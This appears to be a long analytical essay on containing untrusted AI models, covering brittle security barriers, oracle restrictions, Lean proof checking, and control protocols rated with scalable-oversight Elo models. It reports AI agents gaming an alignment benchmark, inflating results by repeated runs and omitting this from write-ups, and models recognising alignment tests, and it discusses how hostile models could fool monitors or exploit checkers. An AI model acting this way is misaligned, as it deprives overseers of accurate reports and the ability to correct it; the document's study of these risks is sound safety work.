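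*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the agents found two ways to attack 1024-bit keys with fewer resources. These methods still cannot break 2048-bit keys. A laboratory that follows the records for breaking keys can see its safety margin shrink and switch to a longer key.

A new mathematical idea can remove the margin all at once. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Because these flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, they have been there from the start. The newer "post-quantum" standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are unaffected. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but both now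 plan to replace the older cryptography in their own systems by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

A barrier that used the affected methods would have depended from the start on a false assumption that ordinary testing would not have revealed. In this case, researchers were looking for weaknesses and reported them to the US government. If an untrusted model found such a weakness while working on something else, the laboratory might never hear about it.

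The replacements also rest on unproved assumptions. In November, Anthropic shared a new attack, for future quantum computers, on some of the kinds of problem behind the NIST standards. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) found that the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks on those standards, and even the older attacks are impractical. But CIRG also warns that scaling up the standards in a certain way would add much less security than experts had believed, and it expects better versions of the attack. It recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly.

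Even a widely trusted assumption can prove false, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to n variables so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts. Better methods had reduced the 2 to a smaller number, but the hypothesis was that the running time would always grow exponentially with n. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted it with a method whose running time grows more slowly, roughly as exp(n/√log n), according to Aaronson (2026).

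The refutation doesn't break any encryption by itself. The term √log n is only about 2.6 when n is a thousand and 3.7 when n is a million, so the new method is still extremely slow on large problems. The refutation still matters for barriers, since computer scientists had trusted the hypothesis largely because nobody had managed to refute it, and most cryptography depends on the same kind of evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI say that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attacks, but failed attacks by people are weak evidence about what a more capable AI could find.

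### Gradual and sudden failure

Screening rules are the barriers most likely to weaken gradually. A rule may screen thousands of actions, and the share of harmful ones it blocks can fall a little with each new model. The laboratory can measure at least part of this decline by planting harmful programs, although these may be easier to catch than a hostile model's.

The other barriers tend to fail all at once. An RSA key gives full protection until somebody factors it, and then it gives none. Better factoring methods shrink the safety margin gradually, but a mathematical discovery can remove the rest of it at once.

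Ordinary software seems to weaken gradually only if we look at many systems together. If 1,000 laboratories each had a different interface, the number of interfaces with a flaw that the model can exploit might rise from 10 to 50 to 200 as models improve. But each laboratory has only one interface, which may stop everything until the model can exploit a flaw and very little after that. Benchmarks like those in Epoch AI's index show the general trend, but not how close a particular interface is to failing.

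Verified software and physical separation are the barriers least vulnerable to rising AI capability. But they can also fail suddenly, even after years without an incident, if the staff have overlooked a connection or made a wrong assumption about the hardware.

The protection left after a failure depends on how the laboratory arranges its barriers. If the interface runs on a machine with no network connection, a flaw might give the model control of that machine but wouldn't connect it to anything else. If the interface is all that separates the model from the company's systems, the same flaw could expose all of them. A second barrier helps most when it depends on a different assumption from the first, since one mathematical discovery could defeat two RSA checks. The laboratory should remove every connection it doesn't need, and use software and cryptography only to protect the ones it must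 keep.

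## How much research a restricted assistant can still do

Even a flawless barrier protects the laboratory only while people keep it in place, and Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen such restrictions. The less useful the isolated model is to its researchers, the stronger that pressure will be. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that the first companies to automate AI research could gain a decisive lead, which gives companies a strong incentive to remove people from the process. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that an organisation may not oversee its AI research even when it can, because of the cost. This evidence is indirect, since neither work is about oracles. But an oracle restriction takes up a lot of researchers' time, so the same pressure should apply to it.

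How much a restriction limits a research assistant's usefulness depends on the kind of research. The laboratory can safely use some results without trusting the model that produced them, but other results are useless unless the reader believes the model's reasoning.

### Four kinds of judge

It helps to sort research outputs by who or what has to judge them.

| Judge | Example | What has to reach a person | What a hostile model could still do |
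|---|---|---|---|
| A proof checker | A proof that an interface passes only text | "Accepted" or "rejected" | Withhold a proof, or exploit a flaw in the checker |
| An automatic test | A faster training program | A score, and the program if people want to use it | Score well without doing what the staff wanted |
| An experiment | Evidence that a training method makes models more honest | The design, the code and an analysis | Design a misleading experiment or misreport the results |
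| An expert's judgement | A case for spending a year on one research direction | The whole argument | Persuade the expert of something false |

A low-bandwidth oracle could deliver the first kind of result and perhaps the second. It could also pick an experiment from a list, but it couldn't design a new one or explain why a research direction is promising. Those tasks require free text that someone has to read and evaluate, which exposes that person to persuasion again.

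### The best case: a machine-checked proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check step by step, using a small program called the kernel. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the release consisted of a four-page note and the source code, without a paper.

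The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof without anyone needing to read all 17 million lines, which nobody could have done in a day. It gave four grounds: the formal statement was correct, the code compiled without errors, the code proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. One of these checkers, nanoda, took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

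A laboratory could build an oracle around this procedure. The untrusted model writes a proof, a separate machine checks it, and the staff learn only whether the checker accepted it. At 40 characters a line, 17 million lines would come to about 5.4 billion bits, but all of them would go to the checker, a program that is not susceptible to persuasion. The staff would receive one bit, which is fewer than the five in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example but could still settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

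If the proof checker is sound, the model can't get a false statement accepted, but it can always get a rejection by submitting an invalid proof. The staff therefore can't take a failed proof as evidence that a statement is false. A hostile model could also prove a hundred harmless theorems and leave out the one that would have helped the laboratory most.

AI has only recently made this kind of research practical on a large scale. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, as Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In September 2026, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and 13 million lines.

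A Lean file is also a program, and compiling it can run other code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) is a mathematician's account of receiving the Fermat proof from Anthropic and putting it in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. The final checks of the Riemann proof ran on an inert export, so malicious code in the source could not affect them. The laboratory should take similar precautions and compile each proof on an isolated machine that it can wipe afterwards.

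### Whether the checker is sound

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it only because of a flaw in the kernel, and an outdated version of nanoda accepted it because of an unrelated flaw. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that his team pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report. According to the Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the kernel flaw also got past Lean's recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs. The notes for *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), released in September, list three soundness flaws found through adversarial testing with AI.

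Experts disagree about how much a second checker helps. Paulson (2026) says in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura answers that the false proof needed a different flaw in each of two programs, and that people who rely on independent checkers must keep them up to date. Both points seem right. A second checker makes it harder for a hostile model to get a false proof accepted, but a model that can find one flaw may be able to find another.

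The better remedy is to prove that the checker itself is correct. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under close human supervision, and a proof that the checker is consistent. According to the proof, everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a false statement unless set theory is inconsistent. The compiler used to build con-leche could still contain a flaw, so con-leche's developers made a second version in Rust, which uses a different compiler. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

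This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel, whose flaws prompted the work, checked the proof about con-leche. A laboratory whose untrusted model had written its proof checker would want other programs to check the proof about that checker too. However, Breitner (2026), who supervised the work, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a flaw in Lean unless asked to.

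A flawed checker fails suddenly, like the other software barriers, but the laboratory can often undo the damage. It can store every proof and, whenever somebody finds a flaw, recheck them all with an improved checker that rejects any bad proofs that relied on that flaw. This is too late only if the staff have already acted irreversibly on a false theorem.

### Whether the statement means what people think

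A sound checker confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the one they care about. In one of Xena's examples, a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is 3 or more. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement more than a year before the proof, and experts had vetted it. Alpöge's own claims fit in two short files, as pengowray shows in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and the other 175,185 files only support them.

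Other statements are much harder to check. In October, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most difficult ones. He also found that in about 38 of 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily have assumed it did.

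Somebody could also write a misleading statement on purpose. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a true but much weaker statement that looked like Goldbach's conjecture, and all six kernel checks accepted its proof. The laboratory can largely avoid this danger by having its staff write the statement before the model sees the problem. The staff may still make mistakes, but the model can't influence them.

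The check also doesn't cover any explanation that comes with the proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI can turn a written proof into a formal one that follows a different argument, so the formal proof may be valid while the written one is wrong. They say this mismatch occurs in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman says in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself. A good checker's result may be enough if the laboratory only needs to know that its interface is secure, but if it wants to build on the idea behind a proof, somebody has to read an explanation that no checker has verified.

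### Alignment research mostly needs other judges

The laboratory originally wanted to know whether its new training method makes models honest. To settle this with a theorem, it would need a mathematical definition of honesty and a way to derive how a huge trained network behaves in every conversation, and nobody has either. Some alignment research does consist of theorems, such as Bengio and colleagues' limit on the chance of a dangerous predictor. A checker could confirm every step of that proof, but not the assumption that C and R are small.

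An automatic test is often the nearest substitute for a proof checker. Anthropic tried this with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which looked for ways to use a weak model to train a stronger one. People may one day face the same problem if they have to train AI that is more capable than they are. Tokenfeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world* reports the results on a scale where 0 means no improvement and 1 means that the stronger model reached its full potential. Human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days, and the Claude copies reached 0.97 after five more days. But these experiments used very small models, and the best method had no effect on the model Anthropic sells. The copies also repeatedly tried to game the test.

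A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the laboratory will get what it wants, even if the model has followed the rules. An oracle could still take the test, since it only has to provide a program for someone else to run and score. The staff would then have to run an experiment with the winning method on their real model before trusting it.

### When the write-up is misleading

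Epoch AI tested whether agents could do this kind of research from start to finish. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, and asked them to invent a new training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

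Sol achieved at most 35% of the human method's gain, and only 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement. Both models reported better results than their methods had achieved, because they had repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than the average. The transcripts show that both models knew the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

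A reader with only the write-ups would probably have concluded that both projects had succeeded. Epoch AI's researchers found otherwise because they had the transcripts and could check each result. This is a serious warning against relying on a model's answers alone, but it applies more to an agent that reports on its own experiments than to a strict oracle. A researcher who runs the experiments herself knows how many she ran. The oracle could still exaggerate what the results mean or present an old idea as new, as both agents did.

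In the experiment, newer models that already knew the human method still failed to match it fully. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. An oracle that can only suggest the right method therefore leaves its researcher with much of the work.

### When an expert has to decide

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used more demanding reviewers. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and asked original authors to review the results. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data fall outside what a model for tabular data can handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments, and full internet access.

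The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned these hypotheses after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. One reviewer called the leap from a few failed signals to a general conclusion "highly non-scientific". A second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all these problems.

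Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The papers were bad in ways an expert could see by reading them. That is mildly reassuring about relying on an oracle's answers, but the experts here had spent months on the same questions, and most people reading an oracle's answers will know less. The agents also weren't trying to deceive anyone, so the study can't show whether experts would notice a deliberate flaw.

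The results also suggest that an oracle restriction divides the work badly. The researcher has to do the engineering herself, even though the agents did it well. She also decides what to try next and when to stop, which is an advantage because the agents made those decisions poorly. It would be better for the model to build and run the experiments while she makes those decisions, but the restriction doesn't allow the model to run code.

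Criticism needs no extra access, so an oracle confined to text could review the laboratory's draft papers almost as well as an unrestricted assistant. The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of self-review, though they buried the most important faults among minor ones. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

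These were two papers and models from the summer of 2026, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. If these models have better research judgement, an oracle's advice will be more useful, but the laboratory will also lose more by not letting the same model act on its own ideas.

### The cost of withholding experiments

Companies already use AI for much of the work that an oracle can't do. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in its November *Technical primer*, AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people set priorities and judge results. AI can also complete longer tasks than before. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, cites estimates by the evaluator METR that in 2022 AI succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 30 seconds,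 and that in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 did so on tasks that take about 12 hours.

In November, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. A competitor that confined its models to answering questions would give up part of this gain. The estimate doesn't show how much, because it covers everything Anthropic's models do, including answering questions.

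How much an oracle restriction slows research depends on how much of the work involves running code and how long people would spend checking an agent that ran it for them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project takes a researcher 100 hours without AI: 20 on ideas and analysis, 60 on writing, running and repairing code, and 20 on judging the results. An oracle might cut the first part to 5 hours. It could also write the code, but she would have to read it, run it and bring back every error message, so the second part might fall only to 35 hours and the whole project to 60. An agent that ran its own code might cut the second part to 5 hours and the whole project to 30. But if people had to spend another 30 hours checking the agent's work, the project would take as long as it did with the oracle.

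The laboratory can give the model some tools and withhold others. Prime Intellect tested how far agents could reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model, letting them run experiments without internet access. None of them invented a fundamentally new method, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 did dramatically better than the other models. Earlier agents may have relied too much on published solutions, so removing the internet might have helped with originality. The test didn't compare the same models with and without access, but it shows that strong agents can do useful experimental work offline. For many projects, withholding the internet would probably hinder research much less than withholding code execution. However, a model that runs experiments on an isolated machine is no longer a strict oracle, and its reports can mislead in the same way as those from Epoch AI's agents.

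### What automation does to oversight

Some of the time lost to a restriction benefits oversight. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap in two ways. Agents produce code, experiments and decisions faster than people can review them, and researchers who no longer work with the code may lose the detailed knowledge needed to find errors. With an oracle, the work moves only as fast as people can run it, and they stay familiar with it because they do it themselves.

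But automation can also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed records, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept. Automation also frees researchers from routine work, and they could use that time for checking. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers might use it to make AI more capable instead, which would leave even more to oversee. Whether using an agent would improve oversight of the laboratory therefore depends partly on what its managers do with the time it frees up.

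Chan and colleagues recommend that companies keep lists of what their AI systems have permission to do, and they consider this one of the easiest measures to start with. Such a list would show most relaxations of an oracle's restrictions, because each new tool would appear on it. It would not show that a tired researcher had started running the oracle's code without reading it, because the oracle's permissions would not have changed.

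## How control depends on the gap between trusted and untrusted models

A laboratory that finds an oracle too slow can let the model run its own experiments while checkers monitor it. This is safe only if the checkers are good enough for the model they are monitoring.

### What the checkers have to be like

A control protocol needs a trusted model that deserves the trust and is capable enough, with people's help, to notice serious misbehaviour. Its checks must also be affordable and finish in time to prevent harm.

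Suppose the untrusted model takes 10,000 actions a day, the trusted model raises a false alarm on 2% of them, and a person needs ten minutes to look into each alarm. That makes 200 false alarms and about 33 hours of work a day, enough for four full-time staff. If the untrusted model's output triples, the laboratory needs twelve or thirteen people, or it has to set the trusted model to raise fewer alarms and miss more real sabotage. How soon a check must finish depends on the action. A check that finishes tomorrow is soon enough for an experiment whose results nobody will use until next week, but too late for files that the model deleted this morning.

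The overseer doesn't have to be as good at research as the model it oversees, because finding a wrong number in a finished analysis is often easier than writing the analysis. Control relies on work being easier to check than to do for enough tasks. That may not be true of designing honesty tests, the task that matters most to this laboratory, because an overseer that can't judge whether a test was well designed is unlikely to be able to tell sabotage from bad luck.

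### Why a more able overseer is harder to trust

Developers can trust a model because it is too weak to plan and hide sabotage, or because there is good evidence that it isn't inclined to. Weakness is the more convincing reason, but a model that can't carry out a complicated plan will probably also fail to recognise one. To catch subtle sabotage, an overseer has to understand the experiment, work out what another model might be trying to achieve, and keep track of many small changes. Committing the sabotage would take much the same abilities.

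A laboratory that wants a more able overseer therefore has to rely on evidence about the model's goals, much of which comes from tests. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) used AI agents to investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often by noticing that a setting looks fake or that a task is a trap. This makes passing an alignment test weaker evidence of a model's goals, though it doesn't mean that models behave worse when they think nobody is testing them.

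How strongly a pass suggests that a model is harmless depends on how likely a hostile model is to fail the test. Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hostile, and that a harmless model always passes. If a hostile model would fail 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of hostility to 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. If a hostile model usually recognises the test and fails only 10% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to 0.09/0.99, or about 9%, so the laboratory learns almost nothing from it.

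Either choice of overseer therefore carries some risk. Suppose an old model, which the laboratory can safely assume is harmless, would catch 60% of sabotage. A newer model has a 10% chance of being hostile, and would catch 90% of sabotage if it is harmless and none if it is hostile. The newer model would catch more on average (81%), but if it were hostile, the laboratory would have no protection and no sign that anything was wrong. Running both models costs more, but if an alarm from either one is enough to stop the work, the laboratory would still catch 60% of sabotage when the newer model is hostile.

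### Rating overseers like chess players

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap. "Scalable oversight" means methods by which weaker systems, or people, supervise stronger ones. Language models played games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tried to stop an opponent, the "Houdini", from getting past it. Each model played both roles and received a separate rating for each.

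The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which only differences matter. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

| Overseer's rating compared with its opponent's | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Level | 50% |
| 200 points behind | 24% |
| 400 points behind | 9% |
| 800 points behind | 1% |

Each 400 points of lead multiplies the leader's odds of winning by ten. The overseer's odds are therefore 1 to 1 when the two are level, 1 to 10 when it is 400 points behind, and 1 to 100 when it is 800 behind. It needs a lead of 800 points to win 99% of the time and 1,200 to win 99.9%. An overseer of equal ability wins only half the time, which is far too low for a safeguard against disasters.

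The decline is smooth because any results fitted to an Elo scale produce a smooth curve. The smoothness is therefore not evidence about how real oversight declines, and some overseers may keep up well until a certain point and then miss nearly everything.

A weaker model can still have the higher rating in a particular game if the game favours the overseer. Engels and colleagues therefore distinguish a model's rating in a game from its general rating, for which they used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They propose that the two are related by a line with a plateau at each end:

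- below a general rating g₁, the game rating stays at its minimum, E₁;
- between g₁ and g₂, it is E₁ + α(g − g₁), where g is the general rating and α is the slope;
- above g₂, it stays at its maximum, E₂.

On the lower plateau, a model doesn't understand the game well enough to play it, just as most toddlers don't understand chess. On the upper plateau, it already plays perfectly. For example, two superintelligent players of noughts and crosses would always draw.

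Engels and colleagues checked this idea on a counting game. Two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then stopping on 6, 11 and 16, because any number the opponent adds can be topped up to five. Models wrote programs to play the game. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose among better ones, and were flat again once models had found the winning strategy, though the weaker models did not fit the curve very well.

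For a laboratory, the plateaus matter as much as the slope. An overseer on the lower plateau is useless, and a modest upgrade won't help. If a small trusted model can reach the upper plateau for checking a task, it doesn't get worse at checking that task as the untrusted model becomes more generally capable, though the untrusted model may get better at sabotage. Checking a formal proof is close to this ideal.

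### What the four games showed

Engels and colleagues then studied four games that resemble oversight more closely. They fitted lines to the ratings and used them to estimate how often the overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer does | What happens as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
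| Debate | Judges which of two opposing debaters is right | Judges improve and debaters stay about level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Looks for a hidden enemy in a group that talks and votes | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Decides whether a program has hidden behaviour | Both sides improve, overseers more slowly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to contain a fictional company's AI in a narrated story | Overseers improve and their opponents stay about level | 9.4% |

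These rates don't come directly from the Elo formula, because 400 points of general ability can be worth more or less than 400 points in a game. They are also the best rates the overseers could achieve if they were allowed to use intermediate models.

The 51.7% result in debate is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time. The results in the other games are lower, but a player acting at random would almost never win those games, so the debate result isn't much better. The slope in debate is still encouraging, because it means that more capable judges do better and more capable debaters don't. On one of the four sets of questions, however, neither side improved much with general ability.

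The slopes favoured the overseer in three of the four games, meaning that overseers gained more from an increase in general ability than their opponents did. Yet two of those games had success rates below 14%. A favourable slope doesn't help overseers much if they start far behind. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend oversight tasks that favour the overseer from the start and reward its improvement more than its opponent's.

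Backdoor Code has the opposite pattern, with a good start for the overseer but a bad slope. Even the strongest opponents in the experiment won barely more than half their games against the weakest overseers. The estimate of 10% is much worse, presumably because it extends the fitted lines to a system stronger than any that played. The slope is also less alarming because it arose from stronger models more often producing a program that met the game's technical requirements. When they did, the overseer was no less likely to catch it. If that held for better models, the slope would flatten once they met the requirements every time.

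The numbers are a poor guide to what would happen in a real laboratory. The players included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now several generations old. They acted as opponents because they were prompted to, not because they had hostile goals, and a model that role-plays an escape might be unable to carry one out. The programs in Backdoor Code were so simple that a person would often have spotted the problem. On the other hand, the debaters always opposed each other, whereas two hostile models might cooperate. The overseers also had no human help, and the Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which answers people like.

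The more durable result is that no single gap is safe for all work. The laboratory would have to measure the slopes for its own tasks. It might find that a trusted model can oversee data analysis by a much more capable system but can't oversee code written by a slightly more capable one.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on newer agents, in which the relative strength of the models behind the agent and its monitor affected how accurately the monitor detected what it was looking for. METR also measured how much it helps to let the monitor read the agent's reasoning. The experiment supports the idea that the gap matters, and METR points out that such experiments can inform which safeguards developers need and how cheaply they can run them. Estimating the slopes reliably for the models of late 2026 would require repeating the measurement on many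 pairs of models and many kinds of research.

### Making each model the next overseer

If the gap between a trusted model and the newest one is too wide, a laboratory could try to cross it in stages. The trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, and if that goes well, the stronger model oversees the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight.

Every stage has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage. More stages make each gap smaller but add another chance to fail. Which effect is stronger depends on how well an overseer does against a system of equal general ability. Call the overseer's rating advantage in that case A, the whole general gap D and the number of stages n. If both sides gain one point in the game for each point of general ability, the formula simplifies to

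P(success) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

For a general gap of 800 points, it gives these results:

| Number of stages | No advantage (A = 0) | A = 400 | A = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

When the overseer has a 400-point advantage, going from one stage to four raises the chance of success from 9% to 33%, but eight stages are worse than four. With no advantage, every added stage lowers the chance of success, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single stage is then always best. Nesting can therefore help only an overseer that already has an advantage.

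In the paper's own games, the best number of stages rose with the gap for Debate, Mafia and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, two stages were best over a middle range of gaps. At larger gaps, one was best, because the opponent's steeper slope had eliminated the overseer's early advantage. The chance of success generally fell as the gap grew, even with the best number of stages.

The multiplication treats the stages as separate games, but real stages might affect one another. Models trained with the same company's methods may share a blind spot, so an error at the second stage could recur at the third and fourth. The scheme also requires more trust than a control protocol, which lets the laboratory go on distrusting the model whose work it checks. Here the laboratory has to promote that model to overseer, and a period without visible misbehaviour doesn't prove that the model is trustworthy. If a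 hostile model gets through at the second stage, it will judge the third, and the laboratory's records may show only successes.

### How repeated risk accumulates

A laboratory doesn't face this risk only once, because it keeps training new models. Let p be the chance that oversight fails on one occasion, and τ the time between occasions. If any failure means a permanent loss of control, Engels and colleagues give the chance of still being in control after time t as

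P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

The time until this chance has fallen to one half is

t½ = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

They call p the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story they describe as apocryphal, Compton supported the first nuclear test because he and his colleagues had put the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere at less than 3 in 100,000.

Suppose the laboratory deploys a new model every three months. If the failure rate p is 1%, the half-life is 69 deployments, or about 17 years. If p is 10%, the half-life is 20 months. The researchers estimated a failure rate of 48.3% for Debate, the best of their four games, which gives a half-life of just over three months. For comparison, they cite US limits of one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation.

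The formula assumes that every failure is permanent, which is pessimistic because a laboratory could recover from many of them. It also assumes that p stays constant, which is optimistic. If p starts at 1% but the gap widens so fast that p doubles with each new model, the chance of still being in control falls below one half after the sixth model, or 18 months instead of 17 years. For a laboratory that plans to rely on control for long, how fast the gap changes therefore matters at least as much as its present size.

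### Whether the gap is widening

A trusted model is usually an older one, so the gap depends on how long developers take to become confident in a model and how much AI improves in the meantime. If a laboratory needs a year of testing and use, the gap is one year's progress. When progress speeds up, the gap widens, even though the trusted models are also improving faster.

METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, makes this easy to picture. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. If the untrusted model can do 12-hour tasks, an overseer one year older could do 4-hour tasks at the earlier pace but only 72-minute tasks at the later one. To keep the gap as it was, the laboratory would have to establish trust in under six months instead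 of a year. The post expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computation. (Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.)

The most striking recent figures are for pretraining, the earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict text. A model's "loss", or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. By this measure alone, a laboratory that used to take a year to establish trust in a model would now have to do it in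 about seven weeks to keep pace.

There are good reasons to doubt that figure. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years' worth of ordinary research at once. gw isn't certain of this but considers it the default explanation. The early part of the record fits it. Mowshowitz, writing as TheZvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from elsewhere. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test used only a small amount of text.

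Other measures also show acceleration, though less extreme. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

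Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's progress on this index became roughly twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, probably when it adopted reasoning models on a large scale, rather than the whole field speeding up twice.

If gw is right, the gap between trusted and untrusted models widens with the jump and narrows again once the laboratory trusts a model developed after the jump. If a company's progress doubles in speed and stays at that rate, as nostalgebraist describes, the gap doubles and then stops growing. The gap would keep widening only if AI kept speeding up its own development, and the laboratory would then have to keep finding faster ways to establish trust.

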